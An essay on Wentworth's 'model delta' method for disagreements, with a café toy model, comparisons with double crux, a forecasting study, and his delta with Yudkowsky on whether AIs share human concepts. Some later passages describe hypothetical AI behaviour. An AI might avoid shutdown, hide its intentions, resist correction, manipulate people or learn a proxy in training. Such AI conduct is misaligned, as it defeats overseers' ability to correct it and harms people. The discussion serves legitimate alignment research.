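# Model deltas: John Wentworth's way of stating a disagreement

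## What a delta is and how to construct one

A delta is a compact way of stating a disagreement. Someone with a settled view of a subject names the one or few beliefs they would have to change to roughly share another person's view. John Wentworth gave the word this meaning in June 2024, in two posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Wentworth, who writes there as johnswentworth, researches AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. Much of his work concerns the conditions under which different minds arrive at the same concepts.

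Wentworth published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* on 10 June and *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* on 12 June. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known figure at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wants to shut down the development of frontier AI systems. Wentworth traces their disagreement to whether AIs come to share human concepts. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. Wentworth traces his disagreement with Christiano to whether it is easy to check that work is good.

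LessWrong's moderators curated both posts, selecting them for wider promotion on the site. The moderator who curated the Yudkowsky post found it the more interesting of the two, because Wentworth and Yudkowsky usually look like allies and the public had seen little of their disagreements.

### World-models as programs

Wentworth pictures a person's world-model, the set of linked beliefs from which they derive their expectations, as a program. When he learns that today is cloudy, a variable called "weather" takes the value "cloudy" at that point in the program's run, and whatever depends on the weather changes with it. Suppose two people run identical programs, except that one parameter is 5 for one of them and 0.3 for the other. Every variable downstream of that parameter may come out differently. The two people will then disagree about many things, some of them seemingly unrelated, and they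 could spend years arguing about them one by one. Wentworth thinks they should look for the parameter that differs instead.

Wentworth defines a delta as "one or a few relatively 'small'/local differences in belief" which, once propagated, account for most of the differences between two people's beliefs. Propagating a change means altering one belief and working out what else in the model changes as a result. The definition is deliberately loose, so a delta can include a few differences when one isn't enough, and it can leave some of the disagreement unexplained.

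A small case shows the arithmetic. Ana and Ben are thinking of opening a café, and they share this model of it:

```
passers_by = 1000               # people a day
share      = 0.05               # fraction who come in
spend      = 6                  # pounds per customer
cost       = 200                # pounds a day

customers  = passers_by * share
takings    = customers * spend
result     = takings - cost
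```

That is Ana's version. Ben's has 0.02 on the second line and is otherwise the same.

| | Ana | Ben | Ana's model with the share set to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers a day | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Takings | £300 | £120 | £120 |
| Daily result | £100 profit | £80 loss | £80 loss |

The café breaks even when about 3.3% of passers-by come in. Ana estimates 5% and Ben estimates 2%, so they give opposite advice about whether to sign the lease. They might argue for a long time about the lease, or about Ben's gloominess, without noticing that they agree about the street, the prices and the rent. If Ana changes only her 5% estimate to 2%, her model makes all the same forecasts as Ben.

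### Setting a value by hand

Wentworth gives a second description for readers who know the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In those terms, a delta is one or a few do() operations that make his model roughly match somebody else's, or the other way round. A causal model in Pearl's sense is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that people use such models to predict the effects of interventions. An intervention, written do(), replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

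Wentworth had already connected this idea to programming in an earlier post, *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs*. His toy program sets x = 4 and constant = 3. A variable called "linear" is 2x + constant, which gives 11, and the result is x² + linear, which gives 27. Applying do() with x = 2 leaves the original program unchanged and produces a copy that differs only in that line. In the copy, "linear" falls to 7 and the result to 11. In a disagreement, Ana can likewise run a copy of her model with Ben's 2% in it and see the results he gets, without giving up her own 5%.

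One can also apply do() to a variable in the middle of the program. Setting "linear" to 0 in the original changes the result to 16, even though x and constant still have the values that would ordinarily make "linear" 11. The altered copy doesn't record why "linear" is 0, and a delta likewise doesn't record why two models differ. Ana can find out that Ben's model differs from hers at the share of passers-by without knowing whether he stood on the pavement with a clicker, lost money on an earlier café, or made the number up. If she had learned from a survey that the true share was 2%, she would have asked how she came to be wrong, and might have started to doubt her £6 as well if both figures came from the same place. With do(), she changes the share without going through any of that reasoning.

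A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* was "a little surprised that that's all" Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagreed about. The commenter thought that two people who differ on something so basic have presumably reasoned or weighed evidence differently, and expected those habits to have produced other disagreements too, probably ones that are harder to pin down. The alternative was that one of the two had seen very strong and very narrow evidence. The commenter allowed that the other disagreements might be second-order.

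That worry is fair, and we can test it in the café example. If Ben's 2% comes from a general distrust of Ana's market research, he should also doubt her figure of 1,000 passers-by, and a delta that changes only the share should fit his other forecasts badly. When a single change fits every forecast compared, either the disagreement really does have a narrow source or the author has compared too few forecasts to find the other differences.

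### The procedure

Wentworth gives no numbered recipe, but both posts follow much the same course:

1. List the differences. Ana writes down everything on which she and Ben expect something different: the customers, the takings, the daily result, the lease.
2. Guess a local change, somewhere in her own model, from which all of these could follow.
3. Propagate it. She makes the change and works through the consequences, including the ones that nobody has argued about yet.
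4. Compare what comes out with what Ben has actually said.
5. State what is left over, and how likely it is that the other value is the right one.

The other party in step 1 has to be one person. A reader asked Wentworth for a delta with the "AI Optimists", a loose group who think the dangers of AI are overstated. Another reader, who was on the group's chat server, objected that its members disagree with one another too much for such a delta to make sense, and suggested picking an individual.

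The posts help least with step 2. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* asked Wentworth whether writing these pieces was changing his own positions. "Mostly not", he answered, because he had known about both deltas for at least a couple of years and had long since taken them into account, so he was mainly explaining them. The posts therefore show what a finished delta looks like but are poor evidence of how well anyone can find one from scratch.

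The propagation in step 3 can change many other beliefs. In the Christiano case, Wentworth traces the effects of one changed belief from the objects in his house to the delegation of research to AI, then to large organisations, the inefficiency of markets and the speed of AI progress. One reader was surprised by how far the effects reached and concluded that if a single belief affects so many ordinary things, it should be easier to find questions that the two people would answer differently and that can be settled today.

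The more of the other person's views the author knows, the more step 4 can establish. Suppose Ana knows only that Ben expects to lose £80 a day. She could reproduce that loss by cutting the share to 2%, cutting the spend to £2.40 a head, or raising the daily cost to £380. If she then learns that he expects 20 customers, she can rule out the last two changes, because both leave her with 50. Wentworth reports each of his own comparisons in one sentence. With the relevant change made, his models "basically" look like Yudkowsky's and "mostly" like Christiano's, as far as he can tell.

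Wentworth also doesn't list the differences that a delta leaves unexplained. He writes only that each delta accounts for most of the places he knows of where his models and the other person's diverge. The commenter who was surprised asked what Yudkowsky and Wentworth would still disagree about if Wentworth changed his mind about the one belief. In the café example, the remaining difference would be easy to state. If Ben forecast a loss of £100 on his 20 customers, the 2% would explain all but £20 of it, and Ana could either report the £20 or add a second change, a daily cost of £220.

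Wentworth gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right about the belief in question, and Christiano approximately zero. Such probabilities affect what the person writing a delta does next. If Ana thinks there is a 15% chance that Ben's 2% is correct and an 85% chance that her own 5% is, her expected profit falls from £100 a day to £73, and she might well want to count some passers-by before signing. If she gives his figure no chance at all, the delta helps her understand Ben but doesn't change her plans.

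### Whose frames, and whose variables

Ana works in her own model throughout. Wentworth says explicitly that he is not trying to pass Yudkowsky's Intellectual Turing Test, which would mean stating Yudkowsky's view so well that people who hold it took him for one of them. He keeps his "own usual frames". Yudkowsky need not recognise the wording, or even the argument, as long as the conclusions are close to his. This makes a delta much easier to write than a faithful account of the other person's view. But the author has checked only that the conclusions agree, and another person can reach the same conclusions by different reasoning.

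That is why Wentworth labels each delta a "best guess", and why the reply of the person described matters so much. Suppose Ana has heard Ben's forecasts of 20 customers and an £80 loss but has never asked him about the street. For all she knows, he thinks that only 2% of passers-by come in, or that 5% come in but only 400 people pass. If she publishes the first guess, Ben can tell her that he agrees with her 5% but thinks the street is quiet. Counting passers-by for a morning would then end the argument, whereas it would have settled nothing if her original guess had been right.

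Yudkowsky offered a correction of this kind in the comments, guessing that more of the disagreement lay elsewhere. Wentworth doubted it at the time and gave a fuller answer a year and a half later, under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, during the site's review of posts from 2024. Christiano did not reply. One reader pointed out that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government, so his published writing lagged well behind what he believed. Someone who writes a delta in that situation is comparing his altered model with an old version of the other person's, without the other person there to correct him.

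Another difficulty is that a change is small or large only relative to a particular program, and Wentworth himself puts "small" in quotation marks. Ana's model has a single line for the share of passers-by who come in, so she can represent Ben's view with one edit. If she had divided the 1,000 into commuters, shoppers and residents, each with its own share, she would have needed three edits to represent the same view, and she might have concluded that she and Ben disagree about nearly everything to do with customers.

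Several readers thought that something like this had happened with Yudkowsky. Wentworth's delta there changes the belief that many different minds converge on largely the same concepts. He researches this belief himself, and in his model it is a single variable that much else depends on. A commenter argued that this is why he splits the disagreement at that point, and that people at MIRI do not think in those terms. Another reader could not tell what it would mean for the belief to be true or false, did not use it in their own reasoning, and preferred to ask directly whether AIs will behave catastrophically in unfamiliar situations. Wentworth cannot give that reader his delta as a single edit, because the reader's model has no corresponding line to change. His "or vice versa" holds for Ana and Ben, who have the same seven lines of code. Between people who have built their models separately,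 a change that takes one edit in one direction may take many in the other.

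## How a delta differs from a double crux

Wentworth presents the delta as his alternative to the crux. A crux for an opinion is a belief that, if you changed your mind about it, would lead you to change the opinion too. Wentworth writes that he doesn't "natively think in terms of cruxes" and finds deltas more natural. LessWrong readers know the word "crux" mainly from double crux, a technique for two people who disagree. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed the technique, and Duncan Sabien's essay *Double Crux* explained it to the public.

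In Sabien's example, two people disagree about whether pupils should wear school uniforms. They look for a second statement they also disagree about, where whichever of them turned out to be wrong would change their mind about uniforms. That statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

In CFAR's procedure, two people first agree on what they disagree about, defining their terms and choosing a specific test case. Each looks for their own cruxes independently, and then they compare results. When they find a candidate, both imagine it being true and being false, and check that they would change their minds. If the statement is still too vague to investigate, they treat it as a new disagreement and start again. Sabien writes in *Double Crux*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the essay, that they have succeeded once they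 accept the same if-then statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they agree that this is the question to investigate.

### Three methods compared

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Intellectual Turing Test in 2011 under the name "ideological Turing test". The person taking the test answers questions as someone with the opposing view would, and people who really hold that view try to pick out the impostor.

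| | Double crux | Delta | Intellectual Turing Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | One disputed conclusion | Most of the differences between two world-models | One view, in its holders' own terms |
| Who takes part | Both people | One author | One author, and judges who hold the view |
| The test | Would each of us change our mind? | Does my changed model match yours? | Can the judges tell the author from one of them? |
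| What comes out | A question to investigate together | A map of the difference | A faithful statement of the view |

Double crux needs both people because, as Sabien argues, each knows the structure of their own beliefs far better than an opponent can guess. He allows for a weak version in which only one person has heard of the technique, but the other still has to be there and willing to talk. Someone writing a delta knows only their own model this well.

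Someone can pass the Turing test and still be unable to write a delta. In the café example, Ana might learn to talk about the street so much like Ben that his friends couldn't tell them apart, without knowing which of her own estimates she would need to change to get his forecasts. She could also find the right estimate but immediately fail the test by giving her own reasons for it.

### When the delta and the crux come apart

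In the original café example, the share of passers-by who come in was both a delta and a double crux. Ana would have given up on the lease if she had accepted Ben's 2%, and Ben would have signed it if he had accepted her 5%. Now suppose the café costs £50 a day to run instead of £200. Ana expects a profit of £250 and Ben expects one of £70, so both want to sign. The delta is unchanged, and it still explains why they forecast different numbers of customers. But they no longer disagree about the lease, so there is no double crux.

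The opposite problem arises when Ana and Ben differ in several places. Suppose Ana estimates that 4% of the 1,000 passers-by come in and spend £6 each, and that costs are £200 a day. Ben's figures are 3%, £5 and £220.

| Estimate exchanged | Ana's result with Ben's figure | Ben's result with Ana's figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | £40 profit | £70 loss |
| Share who come in | £20 loss | £20 loss |
| Spend per customer | Breaks even | £40 loss |
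| Daily cost | £20 profit | £50 loss |
| All three | £70 loss | £40 profit |

The share who come in is a crux for Ana, because using Ben's 3% would turn her profit into a loss. Ben would still expect a loss if he adopted any one of Ana's three estimates, so none of them is a crux for him, and therefore none is a double crux.

Ana and Ben could make a double crux by bundling their smaller disagreements into one about takings. Ana expects £240 a day and Ben expects £150. With his takings she would lose £50, and with hers he would make £20, so the takings are a double crux. A commenter on the handbook chapter pointed out that you can always build a crux this way, and called it "only slightly less cheaty" than naming the disputed conclusion itself. Bundling also makes the question harder to investigate, because Ana and Ben can watch the door of a similar café for an afternoon but can't observe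 their own takings until they have opened.

The delta also gets longer. If Ana changes the share and the spend, she reproduces Ben's 30 customers and his £150 of takings, and her result falls by £90 of the £110 that separates them, which might pass as "most" of the difference. To match him exactly, she has to change all three estimates, which means copying every figure on which they differ. A delta is useful only if it has far fewer edits than the disagreements it explains.

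### How many beliefs does a disagreement rest on?

Gregory Lewis argued in *Contra double crux* (2017) that serious disagreements usually look like this second café. His own opinions about whether God exists, or whether Britain should raise its top rate of tax, rest on many considerations of moderate weight. If someone persuaded him that the argument from evil fails, he would stay fairly sceptical about God, and a believer who came to accept the argument might well keep their faith on other grounds. He therefore thought that cruxes are rare among reasonable people on difficult subjects, and double cruxes much rarer, because both people's opinions have to depend on the same point. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about the quality of MIRI's research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind, but he saw no reason why losing should change Shulman's.

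Lewis also showed that a crux, taken strictly, limits how confident a person can be. If C is a crux for B, then B is false whenever C is false, so B can't be more probable than C. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, can't have the recession as their crux. If it were, they could be at most 60% sure that the tax rise would be bad. Lewis offered to bet that more than a quarter of the "cruxes" named by people who knew the technique would break this rule. He thought that people really find strong considerations rather than cruxes, and that they would do better to copy good philosophers, who list the strongest considerations on each side and first discuss the ones most likely to shift somebody's confidence.

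Sabien replied that most people don't carefully weigh many pieces of evidence. One consideration often far outweighs the rest, and people add many of their other reasons afterwards. Eli Tyre, who taught the technique at CFAR's workshops, answered with an example. You have plenty of reasons to think that a dropped object accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared, such as textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in physics. If you found out that you were on the Moon, you would abandon the figure without doubting any of those reasons. Tyre thought that many stubborn disagreements are like this, because each person takes some background assumption for granted and neither notices that the other doesn't share it.

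Estimates of how often people find double cruxes vary widely. At CFAR's workshops, pairs picked a disagreement and worked on it for about 20 minutes with instructors on hand. Of 124 participants, 49% said they had found a double crux. But in a later discussion under the handbook chapter, a commenter drawing on CFAR's experience put the rate of genuine double cruxes at around 5%, and said that a single belief is the main factor in perhaps a third of cases. In 2017, Sabien wrote that he would lean towards dropping the technique if people could find double cruxes in only 10–25% of disagreements.

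The workshop figure probably includes many strong considerations that participants mistook for cruxes, as Lewis would predict. The 5% figure is an instructor's impression and is no more rigorous, but it does refer to the strict definition. Finding a double crux also seems to matter less than one might expect, since participants who found one rated the value of their conversation 8.08 out of 10, and those who didn't rated it 7.56. According to the same commenter, CFAR came to emphasise "the spirit of double crux", which means habits such as looking for concrete claims and assuming that the other person has reasons.

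Part of Lewis's criticism doesn't apply to deltas. The same belief doesn't have to be decisive for both people, or even for one of them, and a delta can represent a difference in strength as easily as a difference between yes and no. But if opinions rest on dozens of moderately important considerations, Wentworth could change any one of them with little effect on his model. Tyre's Moon suits a delta because one local change alters many predictions without changing the evidence. A delta also has to explain more than a crux does, since Ana's crux only has to reverse her decision about one lease.

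### Looking for cruxes about AI risk

The most thorough search for cruxes about AI took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

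The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views before proposing cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for longer study.

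The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI, rather than anything they had heard from the sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues treat being a crux as a matter of degree. They score a question by how far its answer should shift a forecast on average, allowing for how likely each answer is. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and that forecast would drop to 6.2% if some event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. If the event has a 20% chance of happening, then despite these shifts the question is only about 5–10% as informative, on the study's measure, as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.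 One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

A low score of this kind isn't direct evidence against deltas. The participants were looking for events they could observe by 2030, and a delta can be a belief that nobody will settle for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also notes that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less. But the groups' best cruxes were mostly different, as Ana's and Ben's were. The concerned participants would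 learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

Over longer periods, the disagreement looked more like a delta. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Changing that one date might remove much of the disagreement about this century. However, the researchers also list major differences over how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will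 respond, and nobody has shown that the date accounts for these.

The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. To use invented figures, if one person thinks each step of a five-step argument is 90% likely to hold and another thinks 60%, the first will give the whole argument a 59% chance and the second 8%. Such a difference in reasoning style could itself be a delta, and it would produce disagreements well beyond AI.

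The medians also don't show how varied the groups were. At the end of the study, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%, so those two hardly disagreed about the main question.

The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, which is some way towards passing an ideological Turing test, but this did little to bring their views closer. Ignorance of the arguments may matter more in other disagreements. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. A delta changes an estimate, and someone who has never heard an argument has no estimate of it to change.

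*Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made about AI on a podcast, without involving the disputants themselves. It concluded that the two sides differ mainly over causes and forecasts rather than morals. This is encouraging for deltas, which change beliefs but not values.

Working through a disagreement can be useful even when the two sides converge little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they hadn't. About 41% gave a more complicated answer, and some of them had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does.

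### How readers received the format

In LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2024, one reviewer left much the same comment under both of Wentworth's posts. Double crux felt to the reviewer like "a large ask", because two people have to find a change that matters to both, and the Turing test made authors set aside too much of who they are and what they think. Deltas seemed simpler to work out and let authors keep their own view. The reviewer came away understanding both Wentworth and Christiano better, provided that Wentworth had summarised Christiano well.

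A moderator promoted the Christiano post and praised its simplicity. Another reader objected that simplicity is no virtue if the issue is complex and the author hasn't managed to simplify it, but thought the Yudkowsky post did have a clear lesson.

Wentworth had offered to turn the posts into a series, and readers asked for deltas with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the alignment theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant. One reader tried the format on Wentworth himself. Their biggest delta with him was that they didn't believe different minds converge on largely the same concepts. If they did believe this, they wrote, they would be more optimistic about aligning a single AI system and would give higher priority to coordination failures among many actors.

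## The delta with Yudkowsky: do AIs share human concepts?

Like that reader, Wentworth traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether AIs share human concepts. He thinks that many different minds in the same environment converge on largely the same concepts, a claim he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. His best guess is that Yudkowsky "basically rejects" it and expects AIs to have an ontology, or set of concepts, that is alien to ours in the places that matter. As evidence, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes item 33 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), where Yudkowsky writes that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Yudkowsky thought the contents of GPT-3, an early large language model, very likely wouldn't translate into comprehensible human thinking even if we could read them.

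### Why minds might converge

Wentworth's standard example, which he returns to in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Every time two molecules collide, uncertainty about their velocities multiplies. If each collision made the error ten times bigger, someone who knew a velocity to one part in 10²⁰ would lose track of it after 20 collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. But the collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, those three quantities are all an observer can still use to predict the gas. This holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the chaos is a property of the gas.

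*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) quotes Nate Soares of MIRI on the one exception. Someone who knew the initial conditions precisely enough, and could simulate the whole history, would predict every molecule correctly. Anyone with substantially less knowledge or computing power has to use the same statistical distribution, so a mind that is merely much smarter than ours would predict no better than we do.

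Wentworth thinks many everyday concepts work in a similar way, and in *Alignment By Default* (2020) he argues that "tree" is one of them. The concept leaves out the exact positions of the molecules inside a tree, because they have no predictable effect on anything far away. It includes what you can learn about other trees by studying one.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose Ana and Ben are now studying two well-separated chunks of the gas, X₁ and X₂. They make identical predictions about the chunks, but they may explain them with different latents. Ana's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

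- Mediation: once you know Λ, learning about one chunk tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either chunk alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. If Ana's latent is natural, then any latent Ben chooses determines it, as long as his mediates too. This is because anything you can work out from each chunk alone is information the chunks share, and a latent that mediates has to account for all the information they share.

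Suppose Ana's latent is the temperature plus the position of one molecule in the first chunk. It still mediates, but if Ben's latent is only the temperature, he can't recover the position from it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Ana has her guarantee only if her latent is natural. Ben could use a complete description of either chunk as his latent, since each one mediates. Ana can therefore be sure of finding her latent in his only if she could work it out from each chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Ana and Ben can translate in both directions.

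The theorem also holds approximately, with a bound on the error. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Unless the coin is almost fair, the same side wins both times. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first winner is about 0.058 bits, where one fair toss is worth 1 bit. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. A mind that thinks only about which side wins can therefore translate its concept quite well for a mind that thinks in exact biases.

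These results don't show that human values, or even trees, are natural latents, or how hard the translation is. If Ben tracks every molecule, his model determines the temperature, but he may never calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell expect real minds to use natural latents because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it suits any system that can pass along only a limited amount of information. Their argument is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

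Soares reviewed an earlier version of the mathematics in 2023. He had independently hoped to find concepts that humans and superintelligences must share, but he found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". One theorem, as far as he could tell, worked only with infinitely many variables. Soares wanted it to explain why "window" is a good concept, and there are only finitely many windows. The 2025 theorem answers that complaint because it needs just two variables and tolerates error. But Soares also couldn't see how to get from the mathematics to a concept like "window", and much of that work remains. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as a foothold. They indicate which information a mind must pass around, but reveal much less about how to represent it, or about the laws that connect high-level variables, such as the gas laws.

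### Propagating the change

To get from his own model to Yudkowsky's, Wentworth supposes that the hypothesis fails badly, so that human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into an AI's ontology. He also assumes that people will build superhuman agents that pursue goals, and that humans will have almost no bargaining power against them. Several things then follow:

1. Nobody can give the AI human values, because it has no internal concept that matches them.
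2. It can't reliably follow instructions or do what people mean, because it can't represent what their words mean.
3. Nobody can make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off, unless corrigibility is such a natural concept that it survives translation into a very alien ontology. Yudkowsky has some hope that it is.
4. If the AI wants to keep humans around, it keeps whatever fits its own concept of "human". It may replace us with something cheaper that we wouldn't consider human at all.
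5. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, finds only rough correlations that break down in new situations.

More powerful AIs would have even stranger concepts. They would also be clever enough to see that their goals and ours must eventually diverge, which would give them a reason to hide their intentions. Wentworth writes that in this world a 99% probability of doom would be "entirely reasonable and justified". He adds that he has oversimplified. He expects a translation to exist but to be very long in the AI's internal language, so builders would need extreme precision to get it into the system. Settling for a rough match with human values doesn't avoid the problem, and *AGI Ruin* specifies that Yudkowsky isn't demanding perfect goals or exact human values.

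Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right, which alone adds about 10 to 20 percentage points to his own probability of doom.

The other 80–90% does not make him an optimist. In *Alignment By Default*, he estimated the chance that ordinary deep learning, with some trial and error, would produce an aligned AI. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would aim the AI at this representation. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, which he rounded to about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he still accepted the 10%.

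Even if he were certain about the representation, the total would be only 10–20%, so most of his pessimism about this route comes from the second step. Human raters make systematic errors. If they consistently prefer answers that sound confident, the best prediction of their ratings includes that preference, and an AI trained to score well learns to sound confident. *Alignment By Default* describes one way to avoid this, in which the feedback is good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the AI to work out how the raters behave. Wentworth warns that no feedback may meet both conditions.

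Wentworth's own hopes depend on finding a good target among the AI's concepts and then redirecting its internal search process towards that target, which he calls "retargeting the search". This is impossible if the AI has no usable human concepts. If it has them, researchers still need to learn how to find them, and most of his research is about that.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he expects some noticeable overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and much less for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

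His example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky allowed that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI. But he considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective, and these are the concepts that alignment needs most. A commenter explained that human values might be reflective because people care a lot about their own happiness and pain, and about having some control over their future. By contrast, a robot that only minimises the amount of blue in the world would hardly need to refer to itself.

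Even if an AI has a manageable counterpart of what its builders want, Yudkowsky also isn't confident that machine learning can robustly point the AI at it. "My guess is that more of the disagreement lies here," he wrote.

Wentworth replied that they probably don't disagree much about that, because he doesn't expect machine-learning-style training to aim an AI robustly either. His median guess is that the systems that take off are about one more breakthrough away, on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thinks he does disagree with many other people about how hard AIs are to aim. One of them is the researcher Quintin Pope, who is much more optimistic.

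In a later, fuller answer, Wentworth conceded part of the point about reflective concepts. He wrote that an AI of course won't use "easy to understand" internally the way a person does. But the concept might still be a natural one for predicting people, in which case an AI that models people would have it. Researchers could then use it for alignment, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it or apply it to itself as humans do. He guessed that Yudkowsky would mostly agree. Wentworth also thinks the first jobs he would give a strong AI, mainly hard science and engineering, need few reflective concepts.

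The fuller answer also includes a new delta, because Wentworth had come to think that corrigibility may not be reflective. Yudkowsky describes it by having an AI imagine that it is building another AI while prone to errors, and ask how it would want that AI to behave. That description is very reflective, but the behaviour itself may be simple to describe. Wentworth suspects that it resembles the pursuit of instrumental goals. An agent with an instrumental goal wants it only as part of a larger plan, so it has a reason not to wreck the rest of the plan.

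By this stage, the original delta had narrowed a lot. Yudkowsky and Wentworth agree that AIs may well share our concept of an electron, and neither trusts machine learning to aim an AI. They still seem to differ over corrigibility and human values. Yudkowsky considers these concepts unnatural for an AI, while Wentworth thinks an AI may well represent them. One commenter suggested that there was also a delta between Yudkowsky's views in 2022, when he called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and in 2024, when he expected partial overlap. The commenter acknowledged that the earlier text was a self-described rant and the later one was part of a conversation.

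### Understanding a concept without using it

Several readers asked how a superintelligence could lack human concepts. Language models already describe our world in our terms, and something much smarter should be able to work out what people mean by "company" or "approval".

Wentworth answered with a thought experiment about an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains detailed simulations of people, so it can predict what they will say and do. To get something from them, it works out which sounds from its speaker would lead to that outcome, and makes those sounds. To pass an exam, it predicts which marks on the page will cause the examiner to award points. It never needs the concepts "person", "company" or "approval". The example shows how an AI could be very capable without using human concepts, though nobody expects to build such a machine and Wentworth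 said he was playing devil's advocate.

One reader asked why this would matter if the AI could act exactly as though it understood. Wentworth answered that the AI's goal is also written in its own ontology. If someone asks it to improve a company in a way people would accept after long deliberation, it may brilliantly achieve something different from what that person meant by "company", "accept" and "improve".

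Another commenter described how the difference could stay hidden during training. Suppose developers reward the quantum-field AI for matching a philosopher's judgements. It might learn to predict the philosopher's beliefs, or it might learn to predict the vibrations of the air in one part of his office. Either method gives the right answers while he is in the room. Once he leaves, the AI has to act on what he would have said, and nothing corrects it if it has learned the wrong thing. A sceptic objected that training a model on huge amounts of English strongly favours learning a solid translation into English, and thought that failures of this kind would be obvious and expensive, so companies would want to fix them.

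The sceptic's point is a good one against an AI that can't understand people at all, but an AI can understand a concept without pursuing it. A commenter who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis gave the example of a neighbour who would be delighted if you gave him $10,000. You know this, but he has no way of making you want to do it. Wentworth had made a related point in *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in some humans contains their values, just as their bodies do, but it is hard to specify where in the simulation the values are so that someone could use them as a target.

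The theorem about natural latents doesn't settle this. The quantum-field AI is like Ben when he tracks every molecule, since its model determines the temperature without the AI having to think about temperature. To rule it out, Wentworth needs his further argument that real systems can't store that much information and have to summarise. That seems right for any AI we could build, but it only shows that AIs will use summaries. They could have room for far more detail than we do, and their best summaries may be finer than ours.

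### Would Yudkowsky change his mind?

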